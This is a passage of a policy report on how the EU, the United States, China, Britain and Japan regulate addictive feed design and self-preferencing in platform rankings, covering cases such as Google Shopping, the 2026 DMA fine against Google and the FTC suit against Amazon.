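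Two definitions matter as much for feeds as the bans do. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision", so a feed that manipulates someone into scrolling further could break consumer law even if she buys nothing. They also welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable, but the draft requires a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A grieving user might qualify, but a user who keeps watching upsetting clips after midnight because she is tired probably wouldn't.

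The proposal is more cautious on addictive design. Article 17 names autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks that reward daily use and certain interactions with AI, and mostly requires companies to let users switch such features off. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, observe that this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative part. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for EDRi, an association of digital rights groups, finds the off switch far too weak in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. She notes that the Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models and the consumer experience. She expects a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusal tedious and people blamed the law. Ströbele Romero (2026),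 in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, makes the same comparison.

The default setting can greatly affect how much people watch. Suppose autoplay adds 20 minutes a day to the average person's viewing. If it is on by default and 5 percent of people switch it off, average viewing falls by one minute. If it is off by default and 40 percent switch it on, average viewing falls by 12 minutes. The estimate is crude because people who change the setting may not be average viewers, but the gap is too large for this difference to matter much.

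In a study of 76 Netflix users, Brennan Schaffner and colleagues turned autoplay off for some of them. Those users watched less, so autoplay itself affects how much people watch. Tools that depend on users' initiative are less effective. According to internal TikTok documents that NPR reported on in 2024, a prompt about a 60-minute daily limit reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

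Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs* reports that 72 percent of respondents to the Commission's consultation favoured new binding rules on dark patterns and 70 percent favoured them on addictive design. Domínguez de Olazábal adds that 58 percent of those who supported EU action on addictive design preferred that users opt in to such features. However, people who reply to a consultation are not typical of users, and some who like autoplay have no reason to respond.

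### American laws and lawsuits

American rules on feeds come mostly from the states and mostly protect minors. In 2024, California passed a law that bars platforms from giving minors a feed based on their personal data or past behaviour unless a parent agrees. From January 2027, platforms must also make reasonable efforts to work out who is a minor. New York passed a similar law that year, which takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. Both laws turn these feeds off by default for minors, while the EU requires platforms to let users turn them off.

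Technology companies argue that such laws violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts according to its own content standards. The majority did not decide whether this is also true of a feed that responds only to how users behave. NetChoice, the companies' trade association, also challenged the California law, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block the law's main provisions on feeds. The judges reasoned that whether a feed is speech depends on how it works, so the association couldn't settle the question for all its members at once.

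Whether a recommendation is the platform's own speech also matters under Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects platforms from liability for what other people post. If a recommendation is the platform's own speech, the protection may not cover it. The appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states took that view in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which a mother sued because TikTok had recommended a video of a choking "challenge" to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. Another appeals court decided the opposite in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), holding that arranging other people's posts is part of publishing them. The Supreme Court did not decide the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) and declined to review the Meta decision in October 2025.

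The more a company presents its feed as the product of editorial judgement, the stronger its free-speech claim and the weaker its claim that it merely hosts other people's posts. A company whose algorithm only predicts clicks might have the reverse problem.

In 2026 the EU's highest court ruled that a service can lose hosts' legal protection if it uses an algorithm to control how content spreads (Hof, 2026, *The Algorithm, Singular*). A German court has since discussed which networks might keep that protection, naming Mastodon and Bluesky as examples (Hof, 2026, *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological*). Hof thinks the court misunderstood Bluesky's feeds but sees promise in its reasoning about user control. If other courts adopt that reasoning, platforms could reduce their liability by giving users real control over ranking. That would be a stronger incentive than a rule that only requires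 an opt-out button.

Lawyers for injured users have tried to get around Section 230 by suing over design features, such as endless scrolling and notifications, rather than particular posts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said the apps had addicted her as a child. Both companies said they would appeal. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. TikTok has also reached a settlement in Alabama, but Commission officials quoted by Martin say it "does not go as deep" into recommendations as their own case. The Los Angeles verdict decides only whether these companies harmed this user, but it matters more widely because there are thousands of similar lawsuits.

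### China's rules

China regulated recommendation algorithms earlier and more directly. Its provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since 1 March 2022, require operators to tell users that an algorithm is making recommendations and to publish its basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms. Operators must offer either an option that doesn't target users' personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off, and must comply immediately when users do so. They must also let users choose or delete the tags used to describe them. Operators may not build algorithms that induce addiction or excessive spending, or charge people unreasonably different prices based on their habits.

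On paper, the Chinese provisions give users more than Article 38 gives Europeans, because they cover small services and let people edit their profile as well as reject it. Fines under the provisions are small, at most 100,000 yuan (about €12,000), though regulators can also suspend services and use other laws. In late 2024 the Chinese internet regulator began a campaign against manipulated rankings and feeds that trap people in narrow interests.

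The same provisions require operators to promote "mainstream values" and to show such material prominently, including on home pages and in lists of trending searches. Services that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the government. Chinese users can therefore limit how a company steers them, but the state still influences what the company shows. European and American disputes about speech stem partly from the fear that rules protecting users from an operator's commercial objective will weaken independence from the government, or the reverse.

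### The case against more rules

Critics of the EU's approach say that operators already face too many overlapping laws. Goodwin reports that sceptics expected the Digital Fairness Act to duplicate existing rules instead of improving enforcement. Freshfields' *The EU’s proposed Digital Fairness Act* quotes the Commission's own remark on the "increasing complexity" of European regulation. Domínguez de Olazábal, who wants stricter rules, agrees that it needs to be clearer how the new ban on manipulative interfaces relates to existing consumer law and the DSA. The Commission estimates that its consumer proposals would prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, but that figure includes a value for lost time, which depends on how much scrolling one regards as wasted.

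Compliance costs can also protect the large operators that the rules are meant to restrain. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and estimated that the EU's data protection law drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones. Some of the missing apps may have depended on data that users wouldn't knowingly have given. To limit compliance costs, the DSA exempts small companies from some duties, but Article 10 of the new proposal would apply to every online trader.

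The free-speech objection is strongest where a regulator has to decide which lawful content is harmful in large amounts. The TikTok case concerns videos about sadness that nobody wants to ban. A teenager with depression may find that only the people in these videos describe what she feels, and a feed that deliberately spreads them out could make them harder to find. The government does not have to choose if users can say what they want to see more or less of and the platform follows their choices. The Commission says TikTok fails to do so when users press "not interested".

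Rules against personalisation would leave people who are content with their feeds worse off. Researchers including Guy Aridor, working with Netflix, estimated in 2025 that replacing its recommendations with a list of popular titles would cut viewing by 12 percent and narrow the range of what people watch. Viewing reflects engagement, so the fall doesn't measure how much enjoyment people would lose. But viewers with unusual tastes and the people who make films for them are the most likely to lose out, because people can easily find popular titles without personalised recommendations.

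## Competition rules against biased ranking

Consumer law and the Digital Services Act protect users directly, while competition law protects them mostly indirectly, by stopping a powerful operator from using its ranking to shut out rivals. If a search engine sends shoppers to its own price comparison service, rival services lose visitors and the income and data they need to improve, and some close or stop investing. Shops then have fewer ways to reach customers and may pay more to reach them, a cost they can pass on in their prices.

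The test for manipulation differs from the test for biased ranking under competition rules. Suppose a hotel site that dominates its market owns apartments in Lisbon, lists them first and prominently discloses this. It has hidden nothing from the traveller and exploited no weakness of hers, but a competition regulator may still object because of the effect on other hotels. A video feed that keeps a tired user watching clips at midnight that she will regret can manipulate her without treating any competitor's clips worse than its own.

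### The Google Shopping case

A price comparison service lists offers from many shops, which usually pay when someone clicks through to them. Google launched one in 2002. In 2008 it began showing its own comparison results in a box with pictures at or near the top of its search page. Its ranking algorithms pushed rival comparison sites down but didn't apply to Google's own service. The European Commission opened an investigation in November 2010 and fined Google €2.42 billion on 27 June 2017.

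Much of the Commission's evidence concerned how a result's position affects its traffic. Even the best-placed rival appeared, on average, on page four of the results, and the first result on page two got only about 1 percent of clicks. After certain changes to the algorithms, traffic to some rival sites suddenly fell by 85 percent in Britain and by up to 92 percent in Germany. Google argued that shoppers had moved to Amazon, but that shift could explain a gradual decline better than a sudden one.

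The EU's Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal on 10 September 2024. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining self-preferencing* that the judgment doesn't require dominant companies to treat rivals equally in every case. The Commission won because it had shown that Google, which had great power in search, promoted its own service while demoting its rivals, and was likely to shut them out by doing so. The conduct was worse because comparison sites depended on Google for visitors, people seldom looked past the first few results, and the sites couldn't replace the lost visitors from elsewhere. The Commission did not have to prove that any shopper had bought a worse product.

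Nearly 14 years passed between the opening of the investigation and the final judgment. Franck and Peitz explain that after-the-fact control works poorly for rankings because an operator adjusts its ranking continuously, so there is often no single act to investigate.

### A ban for the largest platforms

EU legislators wrote the Digital Markets Act (DMA) partly to avoid such delays. It applies to companies that the Commission designates as gatekeepers. A company usually qualifies if it has annual EU sales of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a service such as a search engine or marketplace with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The Commission designated Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance (TikTok's owner), Meta and Microsoft in September 2023. It added Booking, which runs Booking.com, in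 May 2024.

Under Article 6(5), a gatekeeper may not rank its own products and services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. It must also apply "transparent, fair and non-discriminatory" conditions to the ranking.

| | Article 102 of the EU treaty, as applied to Google Shopping | Article 6(5) of the DMA |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Companies that dominate a market | Designated gatekeepers |
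| What the Commission must show | Favouritism in special circumstances that can shut out rivals | More favourable ranking than similar outside services get |
| Can the company argue that users benefit? | Yes | Not as a general defence |
| Highest fine | 10% of worldwide turnover | 10%, or 20% for a repeated breach |

In *The Effective Use of Economics in the EU Digital Markets Act*, Fletcher, Crémer and colleagues (2024) regard the smaller role for economic analysis under the Act as deliberate and reasonable. It makes cases simpler, but it also means that the Act forbids favouritism that helps users as well as favouritism that harms them.

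The argument has partly moved from effects to what counts as a separate service. The Commission still has to show that the gatekeeper offers one inside the ranking, and Rijo reports that most disputes now concern this step. Google has said that its local business panels lead only to previews of search results. The consultancy Near Media calls that a misrepresentation, because Google markets the same panels to businesses as a product. A currency converter is also hard to classify, since it could be an answer to a search or a competitor of currency websites.

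### The 2026 decision against Google

On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google under the DMA for the first time. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), Google had given its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results better positions, or visuals and filters that similar services didn't get. The Commission fined Google €460 million for this and €430 million for keeping developers in its app store from freely telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. The trade news site PPC Land (2026) reported an EU official's calculation that the two fines together came to about 0.22 percent of the company's turnover.

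The full decision, the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), also covers trains, maps, translation and games. PPC Land counts nine favoured services in the 153-page decision, including a browser-based solitaire game. *Google failed in pursuit of fine reduction in EU self-preferencing sanction* (Crofts, 2026) reports that Google asked for no fine, or a lower one, arguing that the law was new and unclear. The Commission replied that the company had been at least negligent.

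Google had 60 days, until 21 September, to comply or risk further payments of up to 5 percent of its worldwide turnover. It changed its European search pages on 8 September. The Reuters journalist Foo reports in *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results* that the new layout shows one specialised search engine at the top, followed by two more with fewer details. Below them is a row of individual hotels, airlines or restaurants, without the real-time prices that Google used to show. Google's algorithm still decides the order.

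Google called this the largest reduction in quality in its search engine's 29-year history. It said that tests with millions of users showed high dissatisfaction, and that earlier changes under the DMA had cut free traffic to European businesses' own booking pages by 30 percent. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* that every figure behind the warning comes from Google.

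Some outside evidence supports the claim that hotels lost traffic. PPC Land cites the hotel technology company Mirai, which found 30 percent fewer clicks and 36 percent fewer direct bookings where the DMA applies than in other markets. But Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reports that traffic to intermediary sites stayed largely flat, which fits poorly with Google's complaint that the changes boost intermediaries at the expense of local businesses.

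The Commission's order doesn't require Google to remove prices or links. When Google made a similar complaint in 2025, the competition lawyer Thomas Höppner replied that the company had chosen the changes itself and then blamed the law. Google could have kept its price boxes and let other services fill them on the same terms. The hotels' losses are therefore much stronger evidence about the effects of how Google complied than about the effects of the rule itself.

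The Commission had described changes that Google was testing in July as substantial progress, but it was still assessing some of them and discussing how the decision applies to Google's AI Overviews. Because a generated summary has no ranked positions, equal treatment may have to cover which services it mentions and how it describes them.

Google said in July that it was considering an appeal, which would not have suspended the order. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports that Google challenged a separate order, on sharing search data, in September. Google's rivals began preparing compensation claims within days of the fine, according to Euronews' *Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine* (2026).

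The American government treated the fines as a trade dispute. President Trump threatened to investigate what he called the EU's "robbing" of American companies, and his administration was already preparing new tariffs, Euronews reported in *Brussels slaps €890 million fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026). Teresa Ribera, who leads EU competition policy, answered that the Commission has a duty to apply its laws.

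### New guidelines for dominant companies

Article 102 still matters for companies and services outside the DMA. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted on 3 September 2026, are its first full guidelines on how it applies the article to conduct that excludes competitors. They include a specific framework for assessing self-preferencing, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). Under the guidelines, dominance is generally unlikely, but possible, below a market share of 40 percent.

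The European Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU* explains that the Commission based the guidelines on the EU courts' rulings and its own experience. The guidelines can't override the Google Shopping judgment. A 2024 draft would have presumed that five practices, including predatory pricing and certain exclusive contracts, exclude competitors unless the company proved otherwise. Self-preferencing was not among them. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission moderated even those presumptions after heavy criticism.

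Freshfields argues that the Commission has selected for its guidelines the parts of the case law that make enforcement easier. Abbott (2026), in *Competing Too Well*, thinks the guidelines leave the Commission considerable room to decide when vigorous competition becomes illegal. These criticisms would be stronger against a statute, because the guidelines bind the Commission but not the courts.

### The American case against Amazon

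The United States has no equivalent of Article 6(5). A bill to ban self-preferencing by large platforms stalled in the Senate in 2022. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023, relying mainly on the general law against monopolies.

The FTC alleges that Amazon punishes sellers who charge less elsewhere. Amazon's software scans other shops' prices. The FTC says that when it finds a lower one, Amazon may withdraw the seller's featured offer (the buy box) or push the product so far down the search results that hardly anyone sees it. The FTC also says that nearly 98 percent of purchases go through the featured offer.

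A ranking rule on one site could raise prices on another. In a hypothetical example, a seller charges €20 for a lamp on Amazon and keeps €12 after fees. On its own website it could charge €15, pay €1 in costs and keep €14. If the seller would lose its featured offer on Amazon by charging less elsewhere, it will charge €20 in both places, because most of its customers are on Amazon. A customer who would have bought the lamp from the seller's website then pays €5 more.

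The FTC also alleges that Amazon ranks its own products above others it knows are better, and that it fills search results with irrelevant advertisements because they bring in money.

No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. In September 2024 Judge John Chun allowed the federal claims to proceed and dismissed some of the states' claims, but at that stage a judge must assume the alleged facts are true. Under the schedule set in 2025, a trial without a jury begins in February 2027.

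Amazon says it merely declines to feature badly priced offers, as any shop would. Shoppers have good reason to want the featured offer to be competitive. But if the FTC's account is right, a seller can regain the featured spot by raising its price elsewhere, which doesn't benefit shoppers on Amazon.

### Britain and Japan

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority writes separate rules for each company it designates. It designated Google's search engine in October 2025 and proposed in January 2026 to make Google show that its rankings are fair, including in AI-generated answers. According to TechHelp's *The UK just set legal limits on how Google runs search* (2026), the resulting rules require Google to give substantive replies to sites that ask it to reconsider penalties imposed by its staff, and to offer a dispute process to publishers that staff have excluded from the index. They don't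 let sites challenge every fall in traffic or demand their old ranking back.

Japan's law on smartphone software, in full force since 18 December 2025, forbids the operator of a designated search engine from favouring its own services in search results without a justifiable reason. Google can therefore defend a ranking in Japan by showing such a reason, a defence that Article 6(5) of the EU's Digital Markets Act does not include.

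### What a ban on self-preferencing misses

Franck and Peitz use the term "recommendation power" for a platform's ability to steer users' choices and control the visibility businesses need to reach those users. They conclude that the Digital Markets Act constrains this power in several ways but does not regulate it as such.

Suppose a gatekeeper's hotel site ranks by the traveller's net benefit plus 0.25 times its own revenue. An independent hotel gives her a net benefit of €20 and pays a €15 commission, so it scores 23.75. The site's own apartment gives her €17 and earns the site €30, so it scores 24.5 and comes first. The formula has no term for ownership, but Article 6(5) also covers favouritism by commercial or technical means, so the site has probably broken the rule.

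Now suppose the site sells the apartment to an outside company, which pays the site a €30 commission on each booking. The scores, the order and the traveller's €3 loss stay the same, but the site is no longer favouring its own product. A regulator might still appeal to the requirement of fair and non-discriminatory conditions, but that case would be difficult because the site applies the same revenue weight to every hotel.

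The article also mostly doesn't cover ranking for engagement. Meta and ByteDance are both gatekeepers, but they usually have no product of their own to favour when they rank strangers' posts in their feeds. The effects of those feeds are left to the DSA's risk duties.

Article 6(5) also applies only to large platforms that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers. In October 2024 the Commission decided not to designate X's social network, because it was not an important gateway for businesses to reach users. A hotel site too small to be designated can put its own apartments first without breaching Article 6(5), and Article 102 applies only if the site dominates its market.

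Other parts of the DMA close some of these gaps. For example, a gatekeeper may not stop hotels from charging less on their own websites. A gatekeeper that ranked hotels lower for doing so might be evading this rule, and Franck and Peitz count the DMA's anti-circumvention provisions among its limits on recommender design.

### Specifying and checking a fair ranking

A regulator can forbid favouritism without knowing what the page should look like instead. On the day of the Google decision, several industry groups wrote in a *Joint Industry Statement* (CER, 2026) that the central issue, how compliance will work in practice, remained unresolved. The statement is on the website of CER, an association of European railway companies whose members compete with Google for people looking up trains.

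After the 2017 fine, Google let rival comparison services bid for places in its shopping box against its own shopping unit, which it ran separately. Such an auction can be unequal even if every bidder follows the same rules. Suppose the highest bidder gets a place and pays the second-highest bid, a rival earns 50 cents from each click, and Google's unit earns 45 cents. If both bid what a click is worth to them, the rival wins, pays 45 cents and keeps 5. But if Google's unit can guess the rival's limit and bids 49 cents, the rival keeps only 1 cent and Google collects 49, while the unit's accounts show no loss because it didn't win.

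Whether the Google Shopping remedy worked is still disputed. In June 2026, Google denied before a tribunal that it was still disadvantaging rival comparison sites, according to Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse*.

The Commission took a different approach with Amazon, which made binding commitments in December 2022 to end two European investigations. Amazon promised to apply equal conditions to all sellers when choosing the featured offer, and to show a second offer beside it when the two differ enough in price or delivery. An independent trustee monitors compliance. Outsiders can easily check whether a second offer appears, and shoppers can compare it with the first, but it only helps sellers of the same product, not, for example, a rival brand of batteries further down the page.

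Because Google's new layout reserves places by type of business, giving hotels a place at the top pushes down the booking sites that compete with them for travellers' clicks, and vice versa. The rule against favouring Google's own services doesn't determine how Google should divide the page between the two.

Monitoring is no easier, because a ranking that passes a test in March may have changed by May. A regulator with access to the operator's logs could repeat outcome tests or random swaps after each major change, without writing the ranking formula. It would need staff who can run such tests, and companies would still argue over which services count as similar.

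### What a ban can cost users

The strongest defence of integrated results is that they save users effort. Someone who searches for a restaurant often wants a map, and a search engine with its own map service can show one immediately. The FTC accepted a version of this argument in January 2013, when it closed its own investigation of Google's search results. It found some evidence that Google wanted to weaken rivals, but concluded that the changes to the results page could plausibly be explained as improvements for users.

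To prepare for the DMA, Google removed links to Google Maps from its European search pages. Louis-Daniel Pape and Michelangelo Rossi (2024), in *Is Competition Only One Click Away?*, found that more people then searched for Google Maps by name, with no comparable gain for rival map services. Most of these users seem to have wanted Google's map and now had to take an extra step to reach it. In a survey of 5,000 Europeans that Google cites, 60 percent said they had to search for longer than before the DMA, although memory is a poor measure of past search times. Shoppers also did not gain in the simulation that demoted Amazon's brands.

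These are short-run results. The case for the ban depends on better map or booking services emerging over several years because they can now reach users. Surveys and before-and-after comparisons of traffic cannot measure that. But a regulator should not assume these services will emerge, particularly where users already prefer the gatekeeper's own product.

Integrated results also don't have to come from the operator's own services. Michael Luca, Tim Wu and colleagues tested this in 2015 by showing people two versions of Google's box of local results. One contained Google's own listings, and the other contained listings that Google's ordinary search algorithm picked from across the web. People were about 45 percent more likely to click on the second. Yelp, a review site that had complained about Google, paid for the study, and clicks are an imperfect measure of what serves people. Even so,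 both versions offered the convenience of a box at the top of the page, and participants apparently preferred the one in which Google had to compete for a place.
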